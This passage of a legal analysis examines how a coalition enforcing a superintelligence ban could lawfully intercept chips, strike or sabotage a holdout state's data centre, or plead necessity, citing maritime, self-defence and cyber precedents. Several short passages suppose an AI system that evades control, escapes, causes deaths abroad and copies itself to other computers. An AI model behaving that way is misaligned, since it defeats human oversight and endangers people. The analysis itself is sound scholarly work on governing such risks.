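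McLaughlin (2026), in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding*, finds the seizure difficult to defend on the public evidence. A ship may change its flag during a voyage if it really changes register, and the Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has set a low standard for accepting a state's registration. Other governments cannot ignore a registration just because the flag state supervises its ships badly. McLaughlin allows that the two governments may have had unpublished information, and that Britain's involvement suggests they had at least an arguable case.

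RUSI's *US Boarding Russian-Flagged Oil Tanker Breaks Precedent* reports that more than 40 shadow fleet tankers had joined the Russian register since June 2025. The holdout could likewise register any ship carrying its chips, perhaps after the ship had sailed, making it hard for the coalition to call the ship stateless.

European governments have mostly claimed less authority than the United States. On 22 January 2026 French forces seized the *Grinch* in the Mediterranean for flying a flag it was not entitled to fly, and released it in February after its owner paid a penalty of several million euros. On 13 November an EU naval force boarded the *Midag* in the Mediterranean and confirmed that its flag was false, but let it continue, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026). On 1 December Spanish sailors on another EU mission boarded the *Soufia 1* off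 Oman. The mission cited Article 110, photographed the ship's papers, confirmed that it had no valid flag and released it, according to gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026).

CEPA's *Why Do Seized Russian Tankers Sail Away* argues that such boardings expose forged papers and raise the cost of the trade, but have limited strategic use because Article 110 does not allow a navy to confiscate the ship or try its crew. On 4 December, officials from around 40 countries met in Paris, and about half of those countries promised more boardings and inspections in line with the Law of the Sea Convention. gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026) notes that the agreement gives states no new authority to seize ships and that the United States was not on the published list of supporters.

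These precedents would help the coalition only if the chips travelled on a ship with doubtful papers. Shadow fleet tankers often have doubtful papers because sanctions have cut them off from reputable registers and insurers. The distributor could send its chips in one container among thousands on a properly registered ship, which the coalition would have no grounds to board under Article 110.

### The raid on a cargo bound for Iran

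In November 2025, American special forces boarded a ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka, seized and destroyed goods on their way from China to Iran, and let the ship continue (Faucon and Seligman, *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*, 2025, and later reports). The cargo reportedly included spectrometers and gyroscopes, which have civilian uses but can also make missiles more accurate (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran*, 2025). Because such goods have both civilian and military uses, they are a closer parallel to AI chips than a tanker full of oil is.

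Kurdistan24's *U.S. Forces Board Vessel in Indian Ocean, Seize Cargo Bound for Iran* reports that the responsible American command declined to comment. One possible legal basis for the raid is Security Council Resolution 1929 of 2010, if the disputed snapback of UN sanctions on Iran had validly restored it. That resolution lets states seize and destroy banned goods they find during inspections, but inspections on the high seas still need the flag state's consent. The coalition has no such resolution against the holdout, so it would have even less legal support for a similar raid.

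The United States claimed much wider powers during its conflict with Iran in 2026. On 16 April, three days after it began a naval blockade, it announced that it could search any ship suspected of carrying contraband to Iran, wherever the ship was. A notice circulated by the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC 2026) defined contraband as goods destined for an enemy that "may be susceptible to use in armed conflict". AI chips would easily fit that definition. Lloyd's List reported that the United States also claimed the right to capture contraband anywhere outside neutral territory.

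The law of naval warfare allows a state at war to search neutral merchant ships for contraband. The main modern statement of these rules is the San Remo Manual, which Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German specialist in naval warfare law, regards as a record of customary law. But the rules apply only during an armed conflict. A coalition at peace with the holdout could not use them to search for chips, and it would need a lawful reason to use force before starting a conflict to gain that power.

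## Force and sabotage justified as self-defence or necessity

Once the holdout's 20,000 chips are running in its data centre, the coalition can no longer stop them in transit. Article XII of the draft agreement would let a party sabotage, seize or bomb them. It presents this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that the threat is so large and fast-moving that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions".

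Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. They made theirs explicit because they think the prospect of a strike must deter governments that wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence, and that a clear warning deters better than a vague one. This also let them add safeguards. Article XII requires proportionality, last resort and a public statement, and it forbids a party to use force as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government or extracting resources. If the Executive Council's review goes against the party, the Council can call for sanctions.

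These safeguards offer a non-party little protection. A party can strike without the Executive Council's prior approval. The United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, and only parties can bring complaints. The draft also tells parties to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter because it forbids attacks on civilian objects, which would probably include a data centre that did nothing for the non-party's armed forces.

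Since the holdout is not a party, Article XII can permit against it only what the Charter already permits.

### The ban on force and its exception

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice rejected an argument Britain made to defend its navy's sweeping of mines from Albanian waters without permission. A coalition would be making a similar argument if it claimed that a single air strike falls outside Article 2(4) because it takes no territory and overthrows nobody.

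A threat of force is also unlawful if carrying it out would be. Threatening to destroy the holdout's cluster unless it switches the cluster off would need the same legal justification as the strike itself.

The Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article 51 preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The state must immediately report its actions to the Council, and it bears the burden of justifying them, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out. The public statement under Article XII may be delayed until security permits, so it would not replace this report.

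Not every use of force counts as an armed attack. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the ICJ reserved the term for the gravest forms. In 2005 it rejected Uganda's claim that self-defence justified its military operations in the Congo. The holdout would first cite the court's statement in that case that Article 51 does not allow force outside the article's strict limits to protect "perceived security interests".

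### Attacks under way, imminent attacks and distant threats

Governments disagree about whether a state may use force in self-defence before an attack has begun, though nobody disputes that it may do so afterwards. Some read "occurs" in Article 51 of the UN Charter literally, which rules out acting first. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, said that international law does not permit anticipatory self-defence, the Mail & Guardian reported. The American law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell takes the same view in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*.

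The United States, Britain and many other countries accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They trace the rule to 1837, when a British force crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Middle East Eye explains that lawyers now usually look for clear evidence that the other side intends to strike and a narrow window in which to stop it.

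Very few governments defend the use of force against a threat that is still distant. Even the United States has never adopted that view, according to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), written by a lawyer who has helped draft American self-defence letters to the UN Security Council. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN Secretary-General advised states facing such a threat to take their evidence to the Security Council.

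Some lawyers think the *Caroline* formula puts too much weight on time. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that imminence should also depend on how likely and how large the attack is, and on whether the victim is likely to get another chance to stop it. Britain, the United States and Australia have since endorsed versions of this approach. On its broadest reading, a threat is imminent when the last chance to prevent the harm is about to pass, even if the harm is months away.

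The last-chance argument fits superintelligence better than almost any other danger. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if a finished superintelligence could defeat every other country's armed forces and undermine nuclear deterrence, any attack on the project would have to come before it was finished. They use this to explain why a race for superintelligence could cause a war, but they do not argue that such a war would be lawful.

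The coalition would argue that waiting for an attack makes no sense if nobody would survive to respond. The holdout would question whether this is the last chance to act. Its run would probably not produce superintelligence, so the coalition could still act against a later, more dangerous run. The data centre also cannot move, and a party with aircraft in range could strike it on any of the 14.5 days. If the holdout offered to admit inspectors, the coalition's case would be weaker still, because force is unnecessary while a peaceful way to remove the danger remains.

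The result under each approach depends on how far the project has gone.

| Stage of the project | If an attack must have begun | Under the *Caroline* formula | Under the last-chance approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips arrive | No right to use force | No right to use force | No, since milder measures are still available |
| The run passes 10^24 FLOP | No right to use force | No right to use force | Probably not, since larger runs have ended without disaster |
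| Tests show that the system can evade control, and the holdout carries on and refuses inspection | No right to use force | Doubtful, since nobody is planning an attack | The coalition's best case before any harm |
| The system begins disabling power grids abroad | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable, if force can still stop it |

### An attack that nobody intends

Even the last-chance approach assumes that someone is going to attack, but supporters of a ban mainly fear an accident, in which a government or company loses control of a system it meant to use peacefully.

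The ICJ has treated intention as relevant. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States tried to justify destroying Iranian oil installations partly by citing a mine that had damaged an American-flagged tanker. The Court noted that nobody had shown that Iran laid the mine specifically intending to harm that ship or other American vessels.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that most scholars who have considered the question think a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it means to use force. He disagrees, arguing that a state should answer for the forcible effects that a reasonable state in its position would have foreseen, whether or not it wanted them. He argues that if a government deploys an AI system without adequate training and testing, almost anything the system does is foreseeable. His example is software sent to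 copy another country's data that learns to shut down that country's networks instead.

The coalition could build on this by arguing that the holdout has been warned repeatedly about loss of control, so a catastrophe would be foreseeable and the law should treat it as the holdout's act. This is probably its strongest argument, but it has two gaps. Buchan writes about AI that a state uses in operations against or inside another country, while the holdout is training a model at home that has done nothing abroad. He also discusses what counts as force, but a state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack.

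The holdout could compare its cluster to a badly run nuclear power station. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, governments agreed treaties on early warning and emergency help, but did not claim a right to bomb unsafe reactors. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that AI development by China, a much more powerful rival, is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out self-defence.

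The legal position would change if a system escaped and started causing deaths abroad. The United States and several other governments claim a right to use force against an armed group in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop it, as they did against Islamic State in Syria. The coalition could try to extend that doctrine to an AI system that the holdout no longer controlled. Many states reject the doctrine even for armed groups, and nobody has tested it on software. The holdout might consent to the strike, which would make it lawful. But if the system were a superintelligence, it might by then have copied itself to other computers.

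### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. Israel argued that Iraq meant to make atomic bombs there to use against Israel. In an early version of the last-chance argument, it also said that the reactor was about to start operating and that bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

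Twelve days later all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, rejected the justification. Its *Resolution 487* (1981) strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter, found that Iraq was entitled to redress, and recognised the right of every state to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. According to Just Security, the United States held that Israel had no evidence of a planned Iraqi attack, and that a country's capacity to destroy another is not enough to justify force.

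Osirak is the holdout's best precedent, since the Security Council condemned Israel's strike on a reactor that might eventually have helped Iraq build nuclear weapons. The coalition can distinguish the case because Iraq had joined the NPT and the International Atomic Energy Agency had testified that its inspections there were working satisfactorily. The holdout has joined no comparable treaty and may not have admitted any inspectors, though it could narrow the difference by inviting them before it switched on the cluster. In the same resolution, the Council also noted that Israel had not joined the NPT and called on it to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. A coalition whose members were still training large models could expect the same criticism.

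By contrast, few governments protested Israel's next strike on a reactor, and the Security Council did not condemn it. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. Syria complained that Israel had violated its airspace but denied having a reactor.

Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, so for more than ten years other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject. Syria had its own reasons for not drawing attention to the site. These facts weaken the argument, sometimes made by supporters of preventive strikes, that the silence after the attack amounted to acceptance.

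### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile forces and military commanders on 13 June 2025, saying it faced an imminent threat to its existence. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later and said it was acting in collective self-defence of Israel. Scher and colleagues list these strikes as a precedent for Protective Actions. The Security Council held emergency meetings but adopted no resolution. The G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

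Most international lawyers who commented thought the strikes unlawful. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) quotes the American professor Adil Haque, who found no ongoing or imminent armed attack by Iran on 12 June. A minority defended Israel, usually without relying on its fear of a future bomb. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) accepts that the nuclear threat was not imminent but treats the June operation as part of Israel's defence against a continuing attack. It bases this on Iran's heavy involvement in the violence of armed groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah. That argument would not help a coalition facing a state that had attacked nobody, directly or through others.

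On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked again, on a far larger scale. They carried out nearly nine hundred strikes in twelve hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, according to *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026). Iran hit back at Israel, American bases, and civilian targets in Gulf states that had not attacked it. In a letter to the Council on 10 March, the United States cited an "ongoing" armed conflict, the defence of Israel, and a threat it judged imminent partly from decades of hostile Iranian conduct. The *Crossroads* analysis, which had defended the June operation, found these strikes much harder to justify because the earlier fighting had set back Iran's nuclear programme and been followed by a ceasefire.

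Governments judged the operation less harshly than lawyers did. Canada and Australia supported it within hours. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands shared its aims but declined to judge its legality. Belgium's foreign minister said it did not comply with the rules but was justified for global security. Spain and Italy called it unlawful, and China and Russia condemned it.

The Security Council addressed only Iran's response. On 11 March it voted thirteen to none, with China and Russia abstaining, to condemn Iran's attacks on its neighbours. A Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting, without naming any, received only four votes (Mishra, 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks*).

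### What these reactions prove about the law

Resolution 487 is the clearest evidence that Article 2(4) prohibits preventive strikes, because every Security Council member applied the article to Israel's strike and found it unlawful. The resolution does not settle whether a strike would be lawful if the threat were more imminent or the target had refused inspection. It also imposed no sanctions on Israel, so it is better evidence of the rule than of states' willingness to enforce it.

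The Council's silence about 28 February proves much less. Khachatryan attributes it to the American veto and says it does not amount to a finding that the attack was lawful. Political support is also not the same as opinio juris. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect, and Belgium's minister supported the operation while accepting that it broke the rules. Lawyers call this attitude "illegal but legitimate", a phrase they also applied to NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo.

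Israel and the United States also spoke of armed attacks, imminence and the defence of an ally, and did not claim a general right to destroy dangerous technology. When a state stretches the facts to fit an exception to the ban on using force, it implicitly accepts that it needs an exception.

Supporters of the strikes on Iran reply that a rule requiring a country to wait for a devastating blow cannot last. Sharon (2026), in *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar*, reports experts' view that a dogmatic reading of the Charter fails against tyranny. *Crossroads* identifies the return of a nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, which put a state's survival before its other legal duties. That right would appeal to an AI coalition, since the coalition claims to be protecting everyone's survival. But *Crossroads* also warns that any state could abuse it. The holdout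 state could use it to justify building superintelligence before its rivals did, or attacking coalition data centres first.

The law could change if a wide range of governments openly endorsed several more strikes of this kind as lawful. As of December 2026, the evidence suggests that governments have become more tolerant of violations by powerful states, but not yet that a new rule has formed.

On 7 July 2026, Iranian forces struck three tankers during a ceasefire, and the United States bombed Iran the same night. Khachatryan argues that a state may not use force to punish a breach that is over, because armed reprisals are unlawful. If the holdout promised to admit inspectors and then turned them away, the coalition could respond with countermeasures but could not bomb the site as a penalty.

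An unlawful strike would also give the holdout a right of self-defence. As the victim of an armed attack, it could use necessary and proportionate force against the attacker and ask its allies to help. The coalition's members could not claim self-defence against that response.

### Cyber sabotage

A cyber operation might stop the training run without an explosion. Whether it counts as force depends mainly on its effects. An operation that physically damages property or injures people can breach Article 2(4). Buchan finds that a growing number of states would also treat disabling networks or destroying data as force, if the effects are comparable to those of an ordinary armed attack. A few states, including Norway, would also count sabotage that causes widespread economic damage, but Buchan thinks this position goes too far.

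The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly came from the United States and Israel and had destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges by 2010. Many lawyers consider it a use of force, but Corn and Jensen found that no state had publicly said so. Corn and Jensen think tampering with the data a rival uses to train AI would probably not amount to a use of force.

An operation below that threshold can still break other rules, including the one against intervention. The holdout would argue that it is free to decide whether to develop AI, and that wrecking the run takes away that choice. The coalition would answer that a project endangering other countries is not purely a domestic choice. Corn and Jensen think the outcome depends on what the operation is meant to achieve. They accept that some sabotage of AI development would be unlawful intervention, but think a narrowly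 designed operation could avoid breaking any rule.

Governments disagree more sharply about sovereignty. Britain has said since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids cyber operations that fall short of intervention. Most other governments that have published a position think such a rule exists, but they disagree about what breaches it. France says unauthorised entry into its systems can be a breach, while others look for physical damage, lost functions or interference with government work.

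Whether sabotage against the holdout counts as force could depend on whether it ruins the machines or only spoils a training run. Most governments would probably call it force if the coalition permanently disabled all the chips, but few would if it corrupted one run and left the chips working, though many would still see a breach of sovereignty. Secrecy would not make either operation lawful, and it would be hard to reconcile with Article XII, which requires the acting party to explain itself publicly.

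### Necessity

A coalition that cannot prove self-defence might plead necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act in an emergency. Unlike a countermeasure, a plea of necessity does not require the other state to have done anything wrong, so it could in principle be used against a careful state that never agreed to the prohibition. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation, or if the rule it broke excludes the plea.

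The ICJ applied these conditions in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary had stopped work on the project in 1989 because it feared damage to its groundwater and Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest. But it found the dangers too uncertain, thought Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, such as treating the water, and held that Hungary had helped cause the situation.

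The coalition could rely on the Court's statement that a distant peril can be imminent if its arrival, however far off, is "not thereby any less certain and inevitable". Advocates who believe that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone could say that this describes their case exactly. The holdout would reply that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, a figure that Scher and colleagues themselves cite. That risk is grave, but it makes extinction neither certain nor inevitable, and the risk from this particular run is presumably much lower. The holdout would add that coalition members had created much of the danger by developing the technology.

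On the generally accepted view, even a coalition that met every condition could not use necessity to excuse bombing the data centre. Necessity never excuses a breach of a peremptory norm, such as the prohibition of aggression. The Charter also deals with emergencies, through self-defence and the Security Council. A looser exception for necessity would make the limits in Article 51 pointless.

A minority argue that necessity may excuse smaller uses of force. In 1980 the Commission left open whether it might excuse force short of aggression. Belgium pleaded necessity before the ICJ in 1999 to defend the bombing of Yugoslavia, but the case ended without a ruling on the point. Supporters can also cite the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn its oil before more of it reached the coast, and no state protested.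 But the crew had left, the ship was beyond saving, and Britain attacked nobody's territory, whereas an attack on a data centre would hit a working facility in a country that objects.

Necessity is more useful for measures that involve no force. It might excuse a coalition member that broke a trade treaty by withholding chips, or one whose cyber operation breached the holdout's sovereignty without damaging anything. The member would have to show that no lawful measure, such as inspections, would have worked, and stop once the danger had passed. Even if the plea succeeded, the member might have to compensate the holdout for its losses.
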